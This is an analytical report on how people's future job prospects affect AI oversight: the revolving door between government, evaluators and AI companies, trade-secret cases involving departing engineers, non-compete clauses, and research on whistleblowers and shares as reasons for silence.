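At the start of the airport meeting, Druyun told Sears that she hadn't recused herself from Boeing matters and that they shouldn't be discussing a job, but they discussed one anyway. The next day, Sears emailed other executives about a "non-meeting" and recommended a $250,000 salary and a $50,000 signing bonus.

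Boeing's executives were interested in her talent and experience, and also wanted to keep her away from Lockheed. They chose a post in missile defence because it had no dealings with the Air Force's purchasing staff. This would avoid a conflict of interest after she moved, but it didn't address the one she already had.

The dates prove that Druyun was negotiating a job while making decisions that affected Boeing, which was enough for a conviction, but they don't prove that Boeing got a better deal. She at first denied any favouritism, but confessed after failing a polygraph test, according to Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004). She admitted agreeing to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate, as a "parting gift" to Boeing. She had also given Boeing a European competitor's confidential prices, and later altered a notebook to support her story. Her admission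 about the tankers rests on her own view of what they were worth, but it is much stronger evidence of motive than anything in the offshore case.

Some of Druyun's favours had more to do with her relatives' jobs than her own. In 2000, she agreed to pay Boeing $412 million to settle a dispute over transport aircraft, and she admitted favouring the payment because her son-in-law was looking for a job there (Government Executive, *Ex-Pentagon procurement executive gets jail time*, 2004). She had also asked Sears to help her daughter find work at Boeing. A researcher who compared Druyun's decisions only with her own job prospects would have missed these favours, and a cooling-off period that applied only to her would not have prevented them.

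Eric Miller of the Project On Government Oversight said the Pentagon had described Druyun as a tough negotiator. She may well have been tough with other companies while favouring Boeing, a pattern also seen among credit analysts.

On 1 October 2004, a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison, seven months in community confinement and a $5,000 fine, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004). Boeing had fired Sears the previous November. The company later paid $565 million in a civil settlement that also covered separate claims about rocket-launch contracts.

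Criminal investigators needed private emails and a confession to establish what Druyun had done. If a non-profit AI evaluator suspected one of its own staff of similar conduct, it could search her work email, but it couldn't obtain the developer's messages or threaten her with prison for lying.

### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) spends public money on high-risk science, much of it related to AI. Matt Clifford, its founding chair, had also advised two prime ministers and written the government's plan for AI. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that he joined Anthropic in September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America. ARIA doesn't test or regulate AI models, but its funding and partnerships can help some companies more than others.

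In a letter to Parliament on 18 September, Chris McDonald, the minister responsible for ARIA, said officials had learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). They assessed whether he could remain chair, and in August agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would step aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use information from ARIA to help the company. His appointment became public on 2 September.

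Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the minister for AI that Clifford's plan to keep both roles created a "clear conflict of interest". In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve. Anthropic held that the two roles did not conflict, according to *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026).

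Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, then asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict and to say whether it would review the rules on such moves (the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026)).

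McDonald let Clifford stay as chair until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. Five safeguards applied during this period:

- Clifford had to step aside from decisions about the wider AI sector that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- He could not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and had to keep sensitive government information confidential.
- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and Clifford had to stay out of discussions about possible ones.
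- He could not use his position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties at ARIA, and report any concerns.

ARIA also had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using these safeguards. McDonald defended the original decision as consistent with the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. He called the new safeguards comprehensive but asked officials to consider how the department could handle conflicts more strictly.

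The ban on partnerships is easy to check, because ARIA either signs an agreement or doesn't. The rule on information is much harder to enforce, because Clifford can't forget what he learned as chair. If much of ARIA's research involves AI, a strict reading of the first safeguard would exclude him from a large part of his job, while a loose reading would leave him to judge which benefits to his own employer were disproportionate.

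None of these measures covers the months before officials knew about the job. By 31 July, Clifford intended to join Anthropic, so the company must have become his prospective employer at some earlier date. McDonald doesn't give that date in the letter or mention any review of decisions ARIA made beforehand. McDonald also doesn't include the department's assessment, say whether the government will publish it, or directly answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal.

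The letters contain no example of a decision in which Clifford favoured Anthropic, and he may have treated the company as he would have without the job. To find out, a reviewer would need to know when the talks began, which of ARIA's decisions after that date affected Anthropic or its rivals, and what part Clifford played in them.

Some critics were more concerned about what Clifford would do after the move. According to Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*, Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that a company gains a huge advantage when someone joins it with inside knowledge of government AI policy. The company would have that advantage even if every decision Clifford made in office had been impartial.

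### Counts of moves into the AI industry

Ninety-eight former senior Biden administration officials had gone to work in the AI industry by 3 August 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the number at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir.

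The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, searched for former officials who worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. It judged seniority by job title and responsibilities, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. It defined the industry broadly to include companies that build AI models, chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups.

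The group says it wants to keep these people out of senior posts in any future Democratic administration, especially in AI policy and procurement. This gives it a reason to count generously, although it publishes its criteria and invites corrections. The larger problem is that the count has no baseline. If the researchers checked 1,000 former officials, the 98 they counted would be about 10%, but if they checked 4,000, it would be only about 2.5%. Knowing how many joined banks or drug companies would also help show whether AI companies were unusually attractive.

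Many of these officials would have needed a new job anyway, because political appointees usually leave when the presidency changes hands. The Revolving Door Project accepts that the next administration may have pushed out others who had planned to stay. A known departure date could strengthen career concerns, since everyone affected has to think about their next employer at the same time. But the count doesn't cover what any of them decided in office, so it can't show whether they did anything to please that employer.

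It is more useful as a guide to what AI companies hire former officials to do. The people the group names at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly came from posts in defence, national security and semiconductor policy. Katrina Mulligan, formerly of the Defense Department, leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who worked on the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. In jobs like these, knowing how government works and whom to call probably matters more than skill at finding flaws in a model, so the argument that officials will be rigorous to impress future employers is weaker here than for a post on a safety team. But the group chose which names to highlight, so these examples may not be typical.

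The count also covers only one American administration. It doesn't include staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office or METR, and the newsletter's examples include nobody from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. A good count of evaluators' moves would start with everyone who had tested a developer's models, including those who stayed. It would record whose models they tested, where they went and when, and whether they had come from a developer.

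People can also move to a company from a body that oversees only that company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, became the company's first head of global affairs in 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic appoints Mariano Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief*. The Trust can appoint most of Anthropic's board and advises its leaders on AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. If trustees come to see an executive job as a possible next step, they will have a reason to stay on good terms with the managers they are supposed to oversee, though the appointment doesn't show that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee.

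### What AI policy experts reported

People who work on AI policy may know about pressures that never appear in public records. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about industry influence, mostly with experts in the United States, for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations. Wei, Ezell and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

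Each interview lasted 40–60 minutes. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. He then showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most and whether any were missing. Two of his co-authors independently classified the answers.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition is broader than the capture hypothesis about future jobs, because a company could capture policy without hiring anyone. It also excludes a suspicious job move unless the move leads to a harmful policy.

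The experts were more worried about other forms of influence than about jobs. In 15 interviews they mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, for example by deciding which risks people discuss. They mentioned direct lobbying in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

They disagreed about the revolving door. Several said it was common in Congress, whose former technology staff now lobbied for AI companies, but some did not yet consider it a major problem in AI. Others expected it to grow once governments began to enforce AI rules, because companies would compete to hire the people who had written them. One compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, when few experts were independent of the industry. Another thought the revolving door could eventually reach the scale seen in defence,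 since the interpretation of a single line of law might decide whether a company survives.

Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been critical of the technology industry. After co-founding the French AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from regulatory requirements. His case shows how a person's position can change after a move, once he shares the company's interests, but not that the hope of such a job influenced him in office.

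The interviews show what informed outsiders believed, but not how often future jobs change decisions. Showing interviewees a list may have prompted them to mention things they would not have thought of themselves. They may also notice lobbying more easily than a colleague's private hopes of a future job, so the low ranking of the revolving door is weak evidence that it matters less. When the interviews took place, no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Officials had less power over companies then, and companies had less reason to reward them.

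### Scarce skills and confidential knowledge

The strongest reason to allow these moves is that the people who understand an industry best have usually worked in it. Kendall's greatest concern in her investigation was how easily inspectors moved between government and oil companies, but she acknowledged that the agency relied on hiring people with industry experience. The agency planned a two-year waiting period instead of a ban.

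A former Anthropic engineer might have known on the first day where to look for the gaps that METR found in the company's monitoring. A government testing body would struggle to teach that knowledge to someone who had never worked at an AI developer. But the engineer might also trust her old colleagues' assurances or hope to return to the company. The testing body could let her suggest where to look and ask someone without ties to Anthropic to judge the results.

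Moves in the other direction can help too. A former evaluator who joins a developer's safety team can find flaws before release, when they are cheaper to fix, and can explain to managers why an outside tester will not accept a vague answer. Wei and colleagues interviewed a former congressional staffer who had seen a cryptocurrency exchange send ex-government cybercrime specialists to a hearing. The specialists gave helpful information, mixed with points that suited the company. An AI regulator would probably get the same mixture from a former colleague at a developer, and would need enough expertise of its own to separate the two.

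Companies can also lend expertise to government without hiring its staff. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some government posts depend on outside funding, which companies can help to provide. Technical staff in these posts may prevent badly designed rules. Another expert thought that more technical staff made congressional offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The staff may have spotted real mistakes, or they may have absorbed the industry's view of what was reasonable. It would be even harder to tell which if they also expected to work in the industry later.

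The risks depend partly on what a person knows about other companies. Druyun gave Boeing a competitor's prices while she was still in office. An AI evaluator who had tested three developers and joined one of them could tell her new colleagues from memory how the other two monitor their models. The public might benefit if she passed on a better way to catch dangerous behaviour. But the other two developers would have good reason to give the next evaluator less access, which would make future tests of their models less thorough.

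## Moves to competitors and start-ups

Someone who plans to join a rival or found a company may stay in her old job for months before telling anyone. In that time she may put more effort into work that will help her get hired, and less into problems that will surface after she leaves. No published study appears to have measured whether this happens in AI companies. The closest research covers chief executives of ordinary companies, who tend to hold back long-term spending when they are about to leave or when their shares are about to vest. The court cases from AI companies concern stolen files and offer little evidence about safety decisions.

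### Work before a planned departure

Suppose a manager at an AI company can release a new model now or test it for two more months. The model has a hidden fault, which we will assume has a 2% chance of coming to light in each month after release. If she stays for two years after the release, there is a 38% chance that the fault will come to light while she is still there. If she leaves after three months, the chance is 6%. In either case, she can put the launch on her CV straight away. Planning to leave soon therefore lets her keep the benefit of an early release while avoiding most of the risk of having to deal with the consequences.

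An engineer who moves to a competitor or start-up can't entirely escape the consequences of a risky release, because former colleagues will remember that she pushed for it and may tell her new employer. They are less likely to notice neglect. If she stops updating the system that flags dangerous requests, it may keep working for months, and by the time it fails, her successor will have changed it too.

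Staff who are about to leave may neglect safety work without any bad intention. They prefer tasks they can finish before their last day, so they are more likely to choose work on a scheduled launch than a search for hidden flaws that may have no end date. An engineer who drops an open-ended investigation in her final month may think she is being considerate to her successor.

Employees who plan to found a start-up have a reason to hold back knowledge as well as effort. An engineer who thinks of a better way to detect misuse could propose it at work or save it for her own company. If she saves it, her employer's safeguards stay weaker, and the employer doesn't know what it is missing. Companies use employment contracts to try to prevent this. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, the agreement that staff must sign at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covers ideas, techniques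 and know-how as well as documents. But a company can hardly enforce such a term over an idea that an employee never mentioned.

The next employer may also reward careful work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported that a federal judge, ruling on xAI's later lawsuit against OpenAI, held that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. An applicant to a rival's safety team can therefore expect questions about what she has done. She could explain how she judged a test result too weak to rely on, without revealing the result or the code. Someone who had rushed every test would have less to say to an interviewer who knew the subject.

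Founders have similar reasons to be careful. A person who plans to sell security tools needs customers to believe that she was good at security in her last job, and investors won't want to fund a company that begins with a lawsuit from the founder's old employer. But customers and investors would have to ask the people who took over her safeguards to learn whether she left them in good order.

### Research on short job horizons

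Companies often pay senior staff partly in shares that vest, or become fully theirs, in stages over several years. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) uses this to study how chief executives behave when they care more than usual about the current share price. An executive who will soon be able to sell a large block of shares benefits if profits look strong now, and can raise them by spending less on projects that pay off later.

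Growth in research and development and in capital spending was lower in periods when more of an executive's equity vested. The vesting dates mostly followed from grants made years earlier, so boards are unlikely to have timed them to coincide with a shortage of good projects. This suggests that the executives' short-term interests affected investment decisions.

However, many executives stay at the company after their shares vest and they sell them. An older study, *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991), is closer to the case of a planned departure. It found that chief executives of research-intensive companies spent less on research and development in their final years in office. The reduction was smaller among those who owned more of the company's shares, perhaps because they would still bear part of the cost after they left.

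If the same applies in AI, an engineer who keeps her shares when she moves has a reason to leave her old employer's safeguards working, since a serious incident would lower their value. She no longer has that reason once she has sold them. Shares could also encourage her to support an early launch if she expects to sell soon afterwards, so their effect on safety depends on when she can sell as well as how many she owns.

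These executives differ greatly from AI safety staff. A chief executive can cut a research budget, while an engineer usually controls only her own time. Many departing executives are retiring and have no next employer to impress. Research spending is also a poor proxy for safety work, because most of it at an AI company may go towards making models more capable, so a cut could even slow the arrival of new hazards. The studies support the general claim that people with short time horizons neglect long-term harms, but they can't show how much an AI engineer would neglect them.

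An AI company could study this by using its own records to compare staff who resigned to join a rival with staff who lost their jobs without warning, since the second group had no reason to plan for a shorter stay. If planning to leave affects safety work, those who resigned should have closed fewer safety problems in their last few months, relative to their own earlier work, than those who lost their jobs. The company would need to account for time spent on handovers, and for people who resigned because managers had already moved them off interesting projects.

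### Movement between AI companies

In August 2025, a handful of large companies were recruiting each other's AI researchers, with some offers reaching nine figures over several years, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). Eight xAI employees left for OpenAI around the same time, according to the judge's ruling in xAI's case against OpenAI, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Neither report gives the number who stayed, so they don't show how likely an ordinary employee is to move. The largest offers probably go to a few well-known researchers.

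Senior AI staff can move between employers quickly. Barret Zoph changed employers three times in about two years. He left OpenAI in October 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines, a start-up led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He returned to OpenAI in January 2026, left again in June and then joined Google as a vice-president of research, according to Cadena 3's *Barret Zoph, cofundador de Thinking Machines, se une a Google*. An executive who moves this often may approve a project and be working for a competitor before anyone knows whether the project was safe.

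After his departure from Thinking Machines, the journalist Kylie Robison, citing two sources, reported that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", and a source told Wired that he had passed confidential information to competitors. Both claims, which appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines*, come from unnamed sources and remain unproven. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

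Murati said publicly only that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph, according to Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit*. Simo said that the return of Zoph and two colleagues had been in the works for weeks. Her statement is more relevant to the effect of expected future jobs than the anonymous accusations are, because it suggests that Zoph was discussing a post at a competitor while he was still chief technology officer of Thinking Machines. It doesn't show that he neglected anything there. Finding out would require comparing his decisions before and after the talks began.

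### Stolen trade secrets

Courts have examined two cases in which AI engineers allegedly took files while planning to work elsewhere. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files concerned the chips, networking equipment and software in the data centres where Google trains large AI models.

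Prosecutors alleged that Ding copied files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he was in talks around June 2022 to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. That November he circulated a document describing Zhisuan's experience with Google's computing platform. It included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In December, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the copied files to his own computer.

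The first alleged upload came before the reported talks, so a job offer probably didn't prompt it, although he may already have been hoping for one. He left about 19 months after that upload. A company that checked only what staff did in their final weeks would have missed nearly all of the copying.

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could open much of the material, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of it, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence. But in August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit.

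The seven convictions for theft remained. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* noted that he was by then appealing his conviction.

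The second case is less settled. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, who had helped train its Grok model. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files to a personal system on 25 July, the day he received the last of roughly $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleges that he deleted logs and renamed files to hide the copying, and that he admitted the theft in a handwritten document and in meetings, with his lawyer present.

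These dates resemble what one would expect from the research on executives, since Li had sold much of his stake just before the alleged copying. But xAI chose which dates to stress. It had agreed to help him sell the shares because it hoped to keep him, and an employee might want cash for many reasons.

On 2 September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). It also barred him from discussing the subject with OpenAI's staff. His lawyer had accepted that there would be an order but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a potential criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).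 The order was an emergency measure, due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless extended, and it did not decide whether Li was liable.

xAI then sued OpenAI separately. It pointed to meetings between two engineers, including Li, and OpenAI's recruiters before the alleged downloads. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so", according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. In June she dismissed the revised version for good, as reported in Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI has appealed, arguing that she asked for too much evidence at an early stage, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

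| Case | What a court decided | What remains unproven | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft | That he meant to benefit the Chinese government | Sentenced in September 2026 and appealing |
| xAI against Li | Temporary limits on his work | That he stole xAI's secrets | Emergency order of September 2025 |
| xAI against OpenAI | Case dismissed | That OpenAI encouraged or used any theft | xAI appealed in August 2026 |
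| Barret Zoph | No court case reported | That he passed secrets to competitors | Working at Google |

Taking an employer's secrets is disloyal, but it isn't evidence of biased safety judgement. An engineer who copies files could still argue honestly that a model is too dangerous to release. Another could take no files but spend months accepting weak safety tests because she wants a launch on her CV. xAI's claims against Li and the charges against Ding concern files, not safety tests the engineers ran or releases they approved.

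Theft by departing staff can itself be a safety problem. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model without its developer's safeguards. A file describing how a company monitors its AI agents could help an attacker avoid detection. So a company has good reason to watch for copying by staff who may be about to leave, but finding none wouldn't mean that their safety work was sound.

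### Non-compete clauses and paid leave

xAI relied on confidentiality terms and trade-secret law partly because it is based in California, where courts generally won't enforce a clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor. The main exceptions concern people who sell a business or their share of one. The lawyers for OpenAI, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), also argued that California doesn't recognise "inevitable disclosure". Under that doctrine, a company can sue because a former employee's new job would unavoidably lead her to use its secrets, even without proof that she has done so. The order against Li was narrower than a non-compete clause, because it followed evidence of copying and was meant to end once the files were gone.

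Other American states have different rules. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, adopted a rule that would have banned most non-compete clauses nationwide. A federal court in Texas set it aside before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, which left the matter largely to the states.

In the UK, courts can enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. The government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but didn't legislate, and in November 2025 a new government began consulting on options that included a ban. British employers can also use garden leave, which means paying an employee through her notice period but telling her to stay away from work. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its UK staff to non-compete clauses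 while continuing to pay them.

Non-compete clauses seem to keep people in their jobs. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare inventors in Michigan, before and after the change, with inventors in states that still did not enforce the clauses. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers. The effect was stronger among those who specialised in a narrow technical field, presumably because they had fewer jobs to move to outside it.

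AI safety staff are specialists, so a non-compete clause might limit their job moves more than an ordinary software engineer's. But the Michigan study measured job moves rather than decisions at work, so it can't show whether people who were unable to leave became more careful.

In theory, a non-compete clause could improve safety work in two ways. An employee who can't join a rival for a year has less to gain from impressing it now by rushing a launch or sharing her employer's secrets. She may also stay longer, which makes her more likely to be there when a fault in her work surfaces.

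A disadvantage of non-compete clauses is that they make it more expensive to resign over safety. Suppose an engineer earns $250,000 in salary and $150,000 in shares each year, and a rival would pay her the same. If she can move at once, resigning costs her nothing. Under a one-year clause with no pay, it costs her $400,000. If her employer pays her salary for the year but grants no shares, it costs her $150,000. Paid leave therefore deters resignation much less, but she would still spend a year away from a field where methods and models change within months.

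The freedom to leave can also protect employees who stay. A manager has more reason to listen to an engineer's objection if she could be working for a competitor next week. If the manager knows she would have to spend a year not working first, he can more easily ignore her.

For company employees, the disadvantage probably matters more. A rival gains little if an employee is lenient about her present employer's model, so the clause removes a fairly weak temptation. It does more to discourage theft, but confidentiality terms and orders like the one against Li can deter that without stopping honest staff from leaving. The balance is different for an evaluator who hopes to join the company she is testing, because she has more to gain from leniency.

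If a non-compete clause bars an employee only from rival developers, she can most easily move to a regulator or a non-profit evaluator, so she has more reason to build a record that either would value. A clause that also covered evaluators would remove that incentive and keep her knowledge from the people who test her former employer's models. A company could instead waive the clause for anyone who resigns over a documented safety concern, but staff who only wanted to join a rival would then have a reason to document one.

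## How future job prospects affect disclosure of risks

Staff who see a serious risk at an AI company may worry that if they report it, they will lose their job and struggle to find another. Studies of American companies show that employees who expose fraud often lose their jobs, although many later find work that is at least as good. These studies don't separate the fear of losing a future job from other reasons to stay silent. In AI, the evidence comes from a few public cases, most of which involve valuable shares as well as career prospects.

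### The choices open to an employee

Suppose a safety engineer learns that a test her company relied on for a recent release was faulty, and that the model may be more dangerous than anyone thought. She can stay silent, raise the problem internally, tell a regulator, go public, or resign and then speak.

When an employee sees results that reveal a fault in an AI system, staying silent is the safest choice for her career, at least at first. Other employers can't tell that she knew about the fault unless it causes an incident and investigators find that she had seen the results.

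When an AI employee raises a safety problem internally, her manager's reaction can affect her job prospects. He may be grateful and praise her judgement to future employers. But if he thinks she is obstructive, he can say so in a phone call to a recruiter, and she may never find out. She also needs his reference more than most engineers do, because much of her best work is confidential.

An employee can keep her name from other employers by reporting a risk confidentially to a regulator, but her own company may guess who made the report, especially if only three people saw the faulty results.

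If an employee of an AI developer discloses risks publicly, every prospective employer can find out that she did. This may help her get a job at a regulator or an evaluation body, but a rival developer will want staff who keep confidences.

If an employee resigns before disclosing a risk, the company can no longer dismiss her, but she loses access to the evidence and her knowledge soon becomes outdated. If she has already accepted another job, her new employer may ask her to stay out of the dispute. If she hasn't, she will be looking for work while her accusations are in the news.

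Going public about a risk endangers an employee's career more when few employers could hire her. Suppose, with invented figures, that each suitable employer would normally have a 50% chance of offering her a job, and that going public reduces this to 20%. With 30 employers deciding independently, she would still be almost certain to get an offer. With only five, her chance of getting at least one offer would fall from 97% to 67%, and it would fall further if the five asked each other about her.

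### What happens to employees who expose fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that the company's own management or board had not revealed, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

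Employees kept their names out of the press in 10 of the 27 cases they exposed. Of the 17 whose names became public, 14 said that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

Some also struggled to find other work. One moved between five towns over the next 10 years, and the lawyer for a former assistant treasurer at Xerox predicted that no large American company would ever hire his client again. The exception was a chief executive who resigned from the telecoms company ICG within months of joining, after forcing it to reveal its problems. He was running another company within a year. He had arrived too recently for anyone to blame him for the problems, and exposing them protected his reputation.

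Dyck and colleagues relied on press coverage, which probably favours dramatic cases. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) instead used court records from more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act. This American law lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. The study also traced the later lives of up to 1,168 employees who had brought such suits.

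Retaliation was common here too. Companies fired the employee in more than a third of cases, and the employee reported no retaliation in only 21%. But the longer-term effects on careers were milder. Dey and colleagues used a professional networking site to find career details for 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find a new job. For 52%, the next job was equivalent to the old one or better, and for 10% it was worse. Another 21% became self-employed.

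They also estimated that whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3–8.6% lower than that of similar colleagues, or about $5,500–6,500. They measured each person's income by the median for their neighbourhood, so someone who took a large pay cut but didn't move house would appear to have lost nothing. People with successful careers may also be more likely to keep an online profile, which would make whistleblowers' job outcomes look better than they were.

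About eight years after the lawsuit, 42% of the 89 were working in a different industry. An accountant can do similar work at a hospital or a shipping company, but someone who specialises in testing the most advanced AI models has few places outside the industry to use that skill. AI safety staff would therefore lose more by changing industries than the averages suggest.

Exposing wrongdoing can also help a career if future employers value it. Dyck et al. compared 17 journalists who had uncovered frauds with 154 colleagues in similar posts. Within a year, 18% of the journalists who had uncovered frauds had moved to a better job and none to a worse one. Among their colleagues, 10% had moved to a better job and 12% to a worse one. The numbers are small, but the result makes sense because newspapers hire reporters to find hidden problems. An AI engineer who hopes to join an evaluation body may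 be in a similar position to the journalists, while one who hopes to manage products at a rival is closer to the man from Xerox.

Both studies leave out employees who stayed silent. Those who spoke may have had more savings, better prospects or stronger convictions, so they may have fared better than their silent colleagues would have if they had spoken. Similarly, half of the 20 stock analysts who exposed frauds were already among the top-ranked in their field, compared with about 10% of other analysts covering the same companies.

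### Shares as a reason for silence

Employees who own shares in their company have a reason to stay silent even if they never want another job. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a fixed price and so become more valuable as the share price rises. An employee who reveals that the company has exaggerated its profits will probably reduce the value of her own options.

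Call and colleagues examined 784 shareholder lawsuits over alleged misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. According to a summary by Posner (2016), these companies granted ordinary staff options worth an average of 2.49% of all their shares during the misreporting, compared with 1.62% at other companies. The average at the accused companies was 2.17% before the misreporting began, and it fell to 1.67% after the public learned of it.

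Among the companies accused of misreporting, those where no employee blew the whistle had granted more options.

| Options for ordinary staff, as a share of all company shares | An employee blew the whistle | No employee did |
|---|---:|---:|
| Granted during the misreporting | 1.37% | 2.44% |
| Total held by staff | 3.47% | 6.14% |

According to Posner, Call and colleagues describe their evidence as "circumstantial" because they couldn't observe why employees spoke or stayed silent. Sloan makes the same criticism in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* and finds the evidence puzzling in several respects. Columbia Business School (2016) was less careful, presenting the findings as proof that companies give staff stock options to keep them quiet.

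A company whose share price is rising on false profits may instead grant more options because employees want them, without intending to silence anyone. The figures are also averages for whole companies, so they don't show whether the employees who knew about the misreporting held the options.

Even if options keep people quiet, the study provides little evidence about the effect of future jobs. Researchers could separate the effects of shares and future jobs by looking at employees who have recently sold all their shares. If these employees report more problems than before, shares had been keeping them quiet. If they still say nothing in public but report more through anonymous channels, fear for their future careers is a more likely explanation, although they might also fear losing their present jobs.

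### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, it became public that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion article by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) that calls for stronger legal protection.

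After the press reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. It also released former staff from the promise, except where the promise also bound the company.

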